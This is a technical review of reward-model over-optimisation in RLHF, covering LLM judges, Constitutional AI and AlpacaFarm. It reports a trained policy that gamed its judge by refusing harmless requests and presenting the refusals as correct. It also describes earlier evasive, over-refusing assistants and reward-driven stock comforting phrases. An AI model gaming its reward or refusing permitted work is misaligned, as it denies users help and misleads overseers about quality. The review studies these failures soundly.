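More recent experiments use a prompted language model as the gold standard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to score each response from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, then used these smaller judges to provide the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

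Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Some of the reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and the rest with reinforcement learning alone. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score |
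|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasoning, copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted how well policies trained with it would perform. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the gold judge gave its policies far lower scores at the end of training. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline in gold-judge scores but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, though Liu and colleagues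 tested this only with the 14-billion judge.

The high gold scores of policies trained with the copied reasoning judges did not reflect quality. The scores rose slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read over 100 responses from one such policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to manipulate the judge instead of answering. It refused harmless requests and presented the refusals as correct. The gold judge already had instructions to mark down responses written to win a high score, and further changes to the instructions didn't help.

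Other judges could be manipulated too. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A smaller experiment used judges that compared pairs of responses, which is closer to ordinary preference labelling, and also produced a policy that scored highly by manipulation.

A plausible explanation is that the copied reasoning judges reproduced the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, so a policy that exploited the copy also exploited the original. Gao and colleagues had identified this gap in their own design, which measures the mismatch between proxy and gold model but not between gold model and human intent.

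### Blind spots that people do not share

Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models with the same architecture. The researchers warn that this makes the models correlated, so their findings may not transfer to human labels. A gold model can also be wrong, as it was on the riddle about holes and water. The best of 30,000 responses was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". Most people would choose the sponge, but the pothole answer counted as an improvement because the experiment defined improvement by the gold model's score.

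If a gold model and its proxy share an error, optimisation can exploit it without lowering the gold score. People have blind spots too, but they don't share the proxy's architecture, so they may notice failures that neither model penalises. These experiments are therefore likely to understate how much over-optimisation human judges would find. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed such over-optimisation with human labels.

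Using a gold judge from a different model family reduces the problem. Liu and colleagues avoided a Qwen3 gold judge for this reason, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses a stronger judge from another family, while cautioning that it is not ground truth. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, because it only shifts that judge's scores by a constant. This is correct for a constant shift, but a bias towards some feature of the responses has more effect as the policy produces more of that feature. If both judges have the bias, both scores rise together. So a falling gold score is good evidence of over-optimisation, but a rising one doesn't rule it out. Both scores were still rising in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and they found the failure by reading the responses.

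## Constitutional AI: model labels for harmlessness

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI labels to train an assistant at Anthropic to respond well to harmful requests without human labels about harm. An earlier assistant trained with human labels was harmless but evasive. It often answered sensitive questions with a canned reply such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable question it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation.

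According to the researchers, the policy learned to answer harmful prompts evasively because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers when labelling. Anthropic makes the same point in a policy memo and adds that an assistant that answered every question evasively would be harmless but useless. More labels from the same workers under the same instructions would not have fixed this labeller bias.

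### From a written principle to a soft label

In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then in its revision called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model criticised and rewrote its answer four times for each prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

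The second stage was ordinary RLHF except for the source of the harmlessness labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to a harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, a principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). It then had to complete "The answer is:". One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few worked examples came before the question.

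The label comes from the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)". Suppose these are 0.30 and 0.10, with the rest going to other continuations. Dividing each by their sum gives soft labels of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Training on these pushes the reward model's scores for the two responses towards a gap of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, the same gap as training on labels from 100 people who split 75 to 25.

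Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair of responses. Three warn against preachy, accusatory or condescending answers. Suppose a moralising response would get a label of 0.3 under those three and 0.8 under the other 13. Over many similar pairs, the average label is 0.71, and the reward gap is 0.88 instead of the 1.39 implied by a label of 0.8. They found that a mixture of principles made the reward model more robust than a single principle did, but they judged this by reading responses and give no measurements.

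"Constitutional AI" trained one reward model on 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335.

The researchers had first checked whether language models could judge harm. They wrote 438 pairs of responses, each with a known better answer, many of them involving subtle harms. Large models that reasoned before choosing were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

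### How the policies compared

Bai and colleagues compared the new policies with two trained entirely on human labels.

| Policy | Starting model | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Pretrained model | Human | None |
| Human-label | Pretrained model | Human | Human |
| AI-label | Model fine-tuned on revisions | Human | AI, soft |
| AI-label with reasoning | Model fine-tuned on revisions | Human | AI, after written reasoning |

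Crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time and chose the better response to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 policy snapshots. These comparisons were converted into Elo scores, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so the same lead corresponds to a gap of 0.58 between reward-model scores.

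Both policies trained on AI labels scored significantly higher for harmlessness than the policies trained on human labels, without being much less helpful. Adding written reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The human-label policy's harmlessness score fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive, which would have lowered its score because they had told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. They also trained a model to predict people's ratings of harm on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 harmful prompts. On that scale, the human-label and AI-label policies became steadily less harmful during training, and only the helpful-only policy became more harmful. The scale may be poorly calibrated, since workers differ in how they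 grade, but the results suggest that the human-label policy lost Elo points because of how it refused.

### Evasive answers and stock phrases

The sample responses show the difference in manner. When asked about the best career path for a woman, an earlier Anthropic model trained on human labels said it could not respond, while the AI-label policy with reasoning recommended any career she was passionate about and named engineering, medicine and law among others. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, a human-label model said it did not quite understand, while the AI-label policy took the question as a joke and advised against eating socks.

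Too much training on AI labels caused a different fault. The policy became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues recognised this as the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

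Some of it remains in the samples from the AI-label policy with reasoning, four of which contain the phrase "I'm here to support you", including the reply to someone who wanted to steal from a grocery store. A likely cause is that many of the principles favour a friendly, cordial or thoughtful tone, so a warm phrase helps a response win the comparison whatever the request was.

The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. Labeller bias is easier to correct with AI labels than with human labels, because a researcher can change one sentence and have the model label every pair again.

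### Overconfident labels

Training on the feedback model's probabilities (soft labels) worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* suggests this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers the model gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

The labels lost this calibration when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. For these labels, the researchers used the helpful-only model and told it to think step by step. Its reasoning typically ended by naming the better response, and once the text had named A, the probability of "(A)" was close to 1. The label therefore depended on which argument the model happened to write. If seven in ten of its possible arguments favour A, a good label is about 0.7, but a single argument gives something like 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging over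 several arguments would bring the label back to about 0.7 but take several times as much compute.

Bai and colleagues instead clamped the labels, moving any probability outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap at which the loss on the most confident label is lowest:

| Range allowed | Most confident label | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| No clamping | 0.99, for example | log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 |
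| 20–80% | 0.80 | log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 |
| 40–60% | 0.60 | log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 |

Clamping also penalises overconfidence. On a label of 0.6, a reward model that scores the two responses 4.60 apart has a loss of 1.85, compared with 0.69 if it scored them equally. However, the limit applies only to pairs like those in the data. If A beats B by 0.41 and B beats C by 0.41, A beats C by 0.81. A policy may also find responses that combine more of the favoured features than any labelled response.

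Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly, and 40–60% improved them further, so the main results use the narrower range. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. This evidence is also qualitative.

Clamping the labels to a narrow range did not make them well calibrated. Nearly every label made after reasoning was close to 0 or 1 and so became 0.4 or 0.6. On average, this affects the reward model in the same way as flipping 40% of hard labels at random, but without the random error. For the pair on which seven in ten arguments favour A, the average label drops from about 0.70 to 0.54 and the reward gap from 0.83 to 0.16, well below the 0.85 that a calibrated label of 0.7 would produce. The responses were therefore probably milder more because the incentive was weaker than because the labels' confidence was more accurate. A larger KL coefficient also weakens the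 incentive, but for every kind of prompt, whereas clamping shrank only the gaps for harmlessness and left the human labels for helpfulness unchanged.

### What else differed besides the labels

The AI-label policies started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, which was already more harmless than the helpful-only policy, while the human-label policy started from a pretrained model. This head start cannot explain the whole result, because the fine-tuned model was still more harmful than the final human-label policy. Reinforcement learning on the AI labels then made it more harmless than that policy. It is unknown how harmless the AI-label policies would have become if they had started from a pretrained model.

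The labelled responses also differed. The AI labels compared responses from the same model that reinforcement learning then trained, so the reward model learned from the kind of text it would later score. The researchers suspect that this helps. The human labels for harmlessness came from the team's earlier project. However, all the policies trained on the same prompts during reinforcement learning.

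The instructions may matter most. The workers who supplied the human labels judged only harm, but the workers who tested the policies, hired through a different company, were told to mark down evasion. The human-label policy was therefore trained on one standard and graded by another. The AI-label policies had an advantage because several of the principles covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the revisions in the first stage were rarely evasive. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues' walking robot did better with human labels than with a script because the people had better instructions. Crowdworkers who followed Anthropic's 16 principles might have produced a policy no more evasive than the AI-label ones.

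A cleaner test would have people and a model label the same pairs under the same instructions, and would start both training runs from the same model. Google's later experiments with PaLM 2 come closer to this. In another experiment, Anthropic varied only the constitution, comparing its standard one with one based on public input. People who talked to the two models found no significant difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Both models learned from AI feedback, so the result has no bearing on human labels, but it suggests that quite different principles can lead to similar overall scores.

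### Anthropic's use of AI labels in 2025 and 2026

Constitutional AI is still part of how Anthropic trains its models, though the company discloses little about the role of preference labels in it. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that its training approach built on techniques it had used since 2023, and that the constitution now played a larger role. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses, all of which "can be used" to train later versions. The rankings contain AI labels because they place some responses above others. In the announcement, Anthropic gives no quantities and does not specify whether a reward model learns from the rankings or how many human labels it still collects.

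The 2022 principles were at most a few sentences each. Anthropic's new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, explains at length the reasons for the behaviour it describes and is meant to be the final authority with which all other training should agree. A labeller working from such a text has to weigh competing considerations, whereas the 2022 feedback model applied one short principle at a time.

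There is less evidence from 2025. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, late that year, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training. This does not show that the text guided any preference labels, because a model can also learn such a text by training on it directly.

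Anthropic now reports excessive refusal separately from harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests. The model's rate of harmless responses to single messages was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The evasiveness that prompted the 2022 work is therefore now rare in Anthropic's own tests, but these results cannot show how much of the change is due to AI labels.

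## AlpacaFarm: the same pipeline run on simulated and on human labels

In the Constitutional AI experiments, the starting model and the labelled responses changed along with the labels. Dubois and colleagues kept both fixed in AlpacaFarm, the simulator they built at Stanford. They had people and language models label one model's responses to the same 10,000 instructions, then trained policies on each set of labels. They mainly wanted to know whether a training method that does well on cheap simulated labels also does well on human ones. They also tested whether people would like a policy trained directly on simulated labels, with less encouraging results.

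### Four sources of labels

The experiments started from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers to produce the SFT model, which then wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions for labelling. A further 20,000 unlabelled instructions served as prompts for PPO.

The human labels came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty-four people took a test of 25 pairs, and the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them on more than 70%. The guidelines listed helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but left the decision to each worker's preference. The researchers later discarded the labels of one worker who matched GPT-4's choices only about half the time, which is chance level. This probably removed careless work, but it also means that GPT-4 helped select the human labels it was compared with.

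There were three simulated labellers:

- One GPT-4 prompt, run at temperature 0 so that sampling added no randomness.
- A pool of 13 prompts, five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and worked examples. One favoured long responses and another favoured short ones.
- A noisy pool, which was the same pool with 25% of its labels flipped at random.

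Flipping a label with probability 0.25 has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss half the time, so AlpacaFarm needed a language model for only half of the noisy pool's labels. The pool's labels cost $6 per thousand, compared with $300 per thousand for human labels. AlpacaFarm also randomised the order of the two responses, because the simulated labellers tended to favour the first one.

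### Agreement and consistency

Dubois and colleagues measured how often each labeller agreed with the majority vote of three people. They also measured each labeller's variance, the share of pairs on which a new label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source.

| Labeller | Agreement with human majority | Variance | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | 0.73 |
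| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Pool of 13 | 65% | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Noisy pool | 57.5% (calculated) | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The last column converts the variance into q, the probability that a labeller gives its usual answer, assuming q is the same for every pair. The majority of three labels is then the usual answer with probability m = q³ + 3q²(1 − q), and a fourth label differs from that majority with probability q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m. Setting this last probability equal to the measured variance gives q.

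The calculation fits the data well in the one case where it can be checked. Flipping a quarter of the pool's labels should lower q from 0.80 to 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65, which implies a variance of 0.43, the same as the measured variance. By the same reasoning, flipping about 12% of the labels would have matched the variance of the human labels, so the noisy pool is less consistent than the human annotators it imitates.

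A q of 0.73 means that two of these crowd workers would agree on only about 61% of pairs, while the InstructGPT labellers agreed on about 73%. The researchers caution that a simulator for a more consistent crowd may need less noise.

People and models also differ in ways that similar agreement rates don't show. AlpacaFarm estimates bias by comparing the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human ones, since voting removes much of the random error. The two majorities still differed on 33% of pairs for one of the best GPT-4 prompts, 38% for the pool and 35% for the noisy pool. Random flips cannot make a labeller less biased, so the three-point gap between the two pools shows how rough these estimates are. A vote of four people is noisy too. At q = 0.73, a labeller that always gave people's usual answer would still differ from such a vote on about 18% of pairs. The remaining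 15 points or more suggest labeller bias, meaning that GPT-4 and the pool often had a different usual answer from people.

### When more optimisation lowered the win rate

The researchers evaluated each policy by comparing its responses to 805 new instructions with those of Davinci003 and counting how often the judge preferred the policy's. They then optimised harder against each reward model by running PPO for more steps or drawing more responses for best-of-n. They also optimised harder with expert iteration, which fine-tunes the SFT model on the responses that best-of-n selects.

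| Training labels | Judge | Win rate as optimisation increased |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | Rose, then fell |
| Noisy pool | Pool without flips | Rose, then fell |
| One GPT-4 prompt | The same GPT-4 prompt | Kept rising |

A researcher who used only the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that these methods can run for much longer than they can on human labels. They would also have chosen best-of-1,024 over PPO, because it did much better with GPT-4 labels, even though it did worse with human labels.

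In every row, the judge's preferences were much the same as those of the source of the labels. So the falls in the first two rows come mainly from the reward model failing to reproduce its labeller's preferences, and the rise in the last row shows only that GPT-4 increasingly favoured the responses, and people did not judge that series of policies.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels made the reward models worse. They tested this with best-of-n, training reward models on labels from GPT-4 and from the pool of 13 prompts, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. Without flipping, win rates kept rising as n increased for both sets of labels. Flipping labels caused most of the over-optimisation, while using 13 prompts had little effect by itself. Coste and colleagues later saw the same effect of flipped labels with a gold model.

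The researchers then tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Over-optimisation generally grew with the flip rate, and they chose 25% for the simulator because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimisation. Because they tuned the rate this way, the noisy pool's resemblance to the human curve is weaker evidence for the simulator than a successful prediction would have been.

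Random noise also seems to be only part of the explanation for the human curve. By the calculation above, which is rough because it assumes the same q for every pair, flipping 17.5% of the pool's labels gives a variance of about 0.39. That is already higher than the 0.35 measured for people, yet human labels produced visible over-optimisation and the flipped labels did not. People's errors may cluster on certain kinds of pairs, or their preferences may depend on things a 7-billion-parameter reward model finds hard to learn, such as whether an answer is true. A language model's preferences may be easier for another language model to copy.

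### The ranking of training methods

AlpacaFarm mainly tested its simulator by checking whether it ranked training methods in the same order as a fully human pipeline. In the simulated pipeline, the noisy pool labelled the training pairs and the pool without flips judged the policies, while people did both jobs in the human pipeline. The researchers tuned the methods in simulation first, then trained a few models on human labels with settings in the ranges that had worked. They had to set the KL coefficient separately, at 0.002 for simulated labels and 0.02 for human labels.

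| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Gain over SFT, simulated | Gain over SFT, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | 50.7% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% | 2.5 | −3.6 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

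The gains are more informative than the win rates, because the human and simulated judges scored even the same responses differently. People preferred the SFT model (bottom row), which was not trained on preference labels, to Davinci003 44.3% of the time, while the simulated pool preferred it only 36.7% of the time. This may be partly because simulated labellers favour text from their own model, as AlpacaFarm reports, and four of the pool's 13 prompts used Davinci003.

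Across all the models, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That figure includes models the researchers did not train, such as GPT-4 at the top and the original LLaMA near the bottom, which any reasonable judge would put in the right order. For the six models in the table, all trained by the researchers, the correlation is 0.94.

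Only four of those six methods learned from preference labels. They ranked in the same order in both pipelines, with PPO first, then best-of-n, expert iteration and fine-tuning on preferred responses. This is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of methods, and two random rankings of four methods would match one time in 24. Two further methods did worse than the SFT model during development, so the researchers did not have people judge them.

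The simulator was also less precise than the correlation implies. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and PPO led best-of-n by only 1.8 points in simulation, too little to show which was better. People preferred PPO by a clearer 4.4 points. The simulator predicted PPO's gain almost exactly but did not predict the harm from fine-tuning on preferred responses, which lowered the win rate by more than six points on human labels.

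A researcher could therefore use AlpacaFarm to rule out weak methods cheaply, but should use human labels to compare methods with similar win rates. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend the simulator for choosing between methods, but warn that it may be unsuitable for tuning a method's settings. The latest revision of their paper reports the same win rates as the conference version. It adds a description of direct preference optimisation, which learns from labels without a separate reward model, but gives no win rate for it in this comparison.

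### Longer answers and lists

Human and simulated labels showed similar stylistic preferences. People chose the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and the simulated labellers did so 64% of the time. People chose responses with lists 69% of the time, and the simulated labellers 63%. These are averages, so they could be similar even if people and the simulated labellers favoured length on different pairs. They also do not show that length or lists caused the preference, since a longer answer may also be more complete.

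Training on either kind of label made the responses much longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters.

| Method | Average length, human labels | Average length, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |

Average output length was nearly the same with both kinds of label under best-of-n, but not under PPO. With human labels, the PPO average fell from 683 characters at step 40 to 496 at step 200. With simulated labels, it rose from 638 at step 20 to 863 at step 80. This difference could come from a stronger preference for longer outputs in the simulated labels, but also from the KL coefficient, which was ten times smaller in the simulated runs, or from the different reward scales.

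The samples show the change in style. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence, while a PPO policy gave a numbered list and explained each cause. The longer answer is arguably more useful, but extra length can also hide mistakes. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model replied that the German people did. The policy trained on human labels wrote a short history in which Otto von Bismarck was mayor of the city. The policy trained on simulated labels wrote a longer one in which the Romans conquered Berlin and called it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether any of the training had made the answers more accurate.

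Length also helps to explain AlpacaFarm's most surprising result, that the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy had a higher win rate than ChatGPT when people compared each with the same opponent (55.1% against 52.9%). The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333. In the conference version, Dubois and colleagues call this limit the likely reason for the result. On AlpacaEval, a related benchmark with a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT without the limit had a win rate of 89%, and the PPO policy 44%.

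Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) makes the same reservation in its announcement of AlpacaFarm. It cautions that the results are specific to these instructions and labellers, and that an unknown part of the gain may come from style rather than correctness.

### Simulated labels judged by people

In the ranking test, people judged policies trained on human labels. AlpacaFarm also had people judge policies trained on simulated labels, in a separate test of whether those labels could replace human ones.

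| Policy | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT model | 44% |
| PPO on noisy-pool labels | 43% |

Training on GPT-4 labels produced about half as much improvement as training on human labels. Training on labels from the noisy pool produced no improvement, even though that pool had reproduced the human over-optimisation curve and ranked the methods well. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how faithful a simulator is and how well the models trained in it perform.

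This is partly because the researchers built the noisy pool to test methods, and deliberately made its labels worse by including labellers weaker than GPT-4 and adding the flips. A noisy-pool label agreed with the human majority about 57.5% of the time, compared with 65% for a GPT-4 label, so it carried only about a quarter as much information about what most people preferred.

Noise alone cannot account for the result, however. The best PPO policy trained on the pool's labels gained ten points when judged by the pool but none when judged by people. If the flips had left too little signal to learn from, the policy would also have improved little by the pool's judgement. The reward model had evidently learned much of what the pool preferred despite the flips, but people did not share enough of those preferences. Having people judge a policy trained on the pool's labels without flips would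 show how much of the shortfall came from noise and how much from differing preferences, but AlpacaFarm does not report this test.

The comparison between human and GPT-4 labels supports the same conclusion. One person's label and one GPT-4 label agreed with the human majority about equally often, yet the policies trained on these labels finished five points apart. This is probably because GPT-4 was far more consistent than a person, so more of its disagreements with the majority came from bias and fewer from noise.

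The five-point lead of human labels is uncertain, partly because the final judges appear to have come from the same group of crowdworkers who labelled the training pairs. Dubois and colleagues describe recruiting crowdworkers only once, and they report in the conference version that 13 crowdworkers provided the human validation. If so, a policy trained on these workers' preferences, including their personal tastes, would have had an advantage when the same workers graded it, just as scripted labels have an advantage when the script's own reward measures success. Judges from a different group might have found a smaller difference.

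The policies also came from different points in PPO training. The GPT-4 policy came from step 30 and the noisy-pool policy from step 40. The researchers evaluated the human-label policy at several points and found that performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps. If they chose the human-label policy by its win rate with human judges, this favoured it slightly, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The simulated-label policies may not have had the same advantage.

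GPT-4 may also have had the advantage of supplying more labels. The published weights of a policy trained on its labels are named *tatsu-lab/alpaca-farm-ppo-sim-gpt4-20k-wdiff*. The "20k" could mean 20,000 preference labels, twice as many as people supplied, or the 20,000 unlabelled instructions used for PPO. If it means labels, and if this is the policy that people judged, the policy trained on human labels did better with half as many labels.

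With 805 instructions, each win rate has a sampling standard error of about 1.75 points. If we treat the results as independent, the 95% interval for the lead of human labels over GPT-4 labels is roughly 0 to 10 points. The one-point difference between the noisy-pool policy and the SFT model could easily be due to chance. These estimates don't include variation between training runs, which could be large.

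The experiment also covers a narrow range of conditions. Every trained policy started from LLaMA 7B, and the instructions were simple, single-turn requests. To check that these were realistic, AlpacaFarm also used 200 requests that people had sent to a public demonstration. Simulated win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (R² = 0.97). This supports the choice of instructions for simple use, but not for long conversations or difficult technical work, where a crowdworker may be a worse judge than a language model. The simulated labellers were models from 2023, and newer models might match people's preferences more or less closely.

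Stanford CRFM describes the transfer from simulated labels to human judges as potentially brittle because it depends on the choice of simulated labeller. It may also depend on the amount of training. GPT-4 kept rating the GPT-4-label policy higher with further optimisation, but people judged that policy only at step 30. Its 50% result could therefore be below the best those labels can achieve, or close to the point where people would have started to see a decline.

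## How strong the KL penalty should be when the reward scale changes

AlpacaFarm uses a KL coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. It explains only that a suitable value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores and on when training stops. If scale accounts for the tenfold difference, the reward model trained on simulated labels produced much smaller scores, and the lower coefficient only compensated for that. If early stopping accounts for it, the coefficient may have had so little effect that the difference is nearly meaningless.

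### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where E_π is the average over the policy's responses. The policy with the highest J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting that in place of r(y) in J gives

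J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. KL(π, π*) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes J.

The best policy depends on the scores and β only through the ratio r/β, where r is the score. Multiplying every score and β by the same number therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and whether a β of 0.02 is a strong or weak penalty depends on the scale of the scores.

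If the reference policy writes responses A and B equally often and 70% of labels favour A, the score gap between them is 0.85. At β = 1, the best policy writes A and B in the ratio 70 to 30, the same split as the labels. Lowering β to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random reduces the share favouring A to 60% and the score gap to 0.41. At β = 0.1, the odds are then 58 to 1, and lowering β to 0.048 restores them to about 4,800 to 1.

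### From the spread of the scores to a KL divergence

The same formula gives a rough conversion from β to nats. Suppose that the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Weighting this distribution by e^(r/β) moves its mean to σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged, and log Z equals σ²/(2β²). The KL divergence is the average of r/β − log Z under the best policy:

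KL = σ²/β² − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

| Spread σ | β | KL of the best policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1,250 |

These figures are illustrative and don't predict results for any real model. They show that KL divergence depends on the square of the reward's spread, σ, so a modest change of scale at a fixed β can greatly change how far the trained policy ends up from the reference policy. To aim for a KL divergence of K nats, one would set β = σ/√(2K).

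The bottom row uses AlpacaFarm's coefficient for human labels. A policy 1,250 nats from its reference would have an average score 50 standard deviations above its starting point, but no real reward model scores any response that high. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023), a later study with the same human-label reward model, found the best win rates much closer to the reference, at about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a response of 200 tokens. For a β of 0.02 alone to hold a policy at 24 nats, σ would have to be about 0.14. Scores that close together imply a split of only about 54 to 46 on a typical pair, and the crowdworkers were more consistent than that.

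Early stopping therefore probably did much to limit how far the policy moved. In the Gaussian example with σ = 1, a policy at 15 nats can gain another 0.18 points of reward for one more nat, while a β of 0.02 subtracts only 0.02. The gain is nine times the penalty, and at β = 0.002 it is ninety times the penalty. In both cases the policy would keep moving until someone stopped the run. Dubois and colleagues scheduled 390 PPO steps but found that performance typically peaked very early.

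A detail of their PPO code also supports this. PPO updates the policy using advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected, and Dubois and colleagues rescaled the advantages to a standard size in every batch. If the penalty is negligible, this rescaling removes almost all the effect of doubling the scores, so the reward scale affects training only to the extent that the penalty does.

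PPO can also end well short of the best policy without deliberate early stopping. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a small model to write positive text, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. Because they knew the reward, they could estimate the best policy, π*, by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After two million samples, the trained policies still had clearly lower rewards than the best policy at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

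### How labels set the scale

Flipping a quarter of the labels at random, as AlpacaFarm does to imitate human inconsistency, turns a share p into 0.5p + 0.25. The score gaps shrink, but not all by the same factor:

| Share for A before flipping | Gap | Share after | Gap after | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.39 |
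| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| 100% | no finite value | 75% | 1.10 | – |

No pair in the data can have a reward gap above log 3, or 1.10. Flipping labels shrinks the gaps for clear preferences more than for close ones, so no single change to β can correct both. Halving β restores the original strength of the reward gap relative to the KL penalty for close pairs, but leaves it too weak for clear ones.

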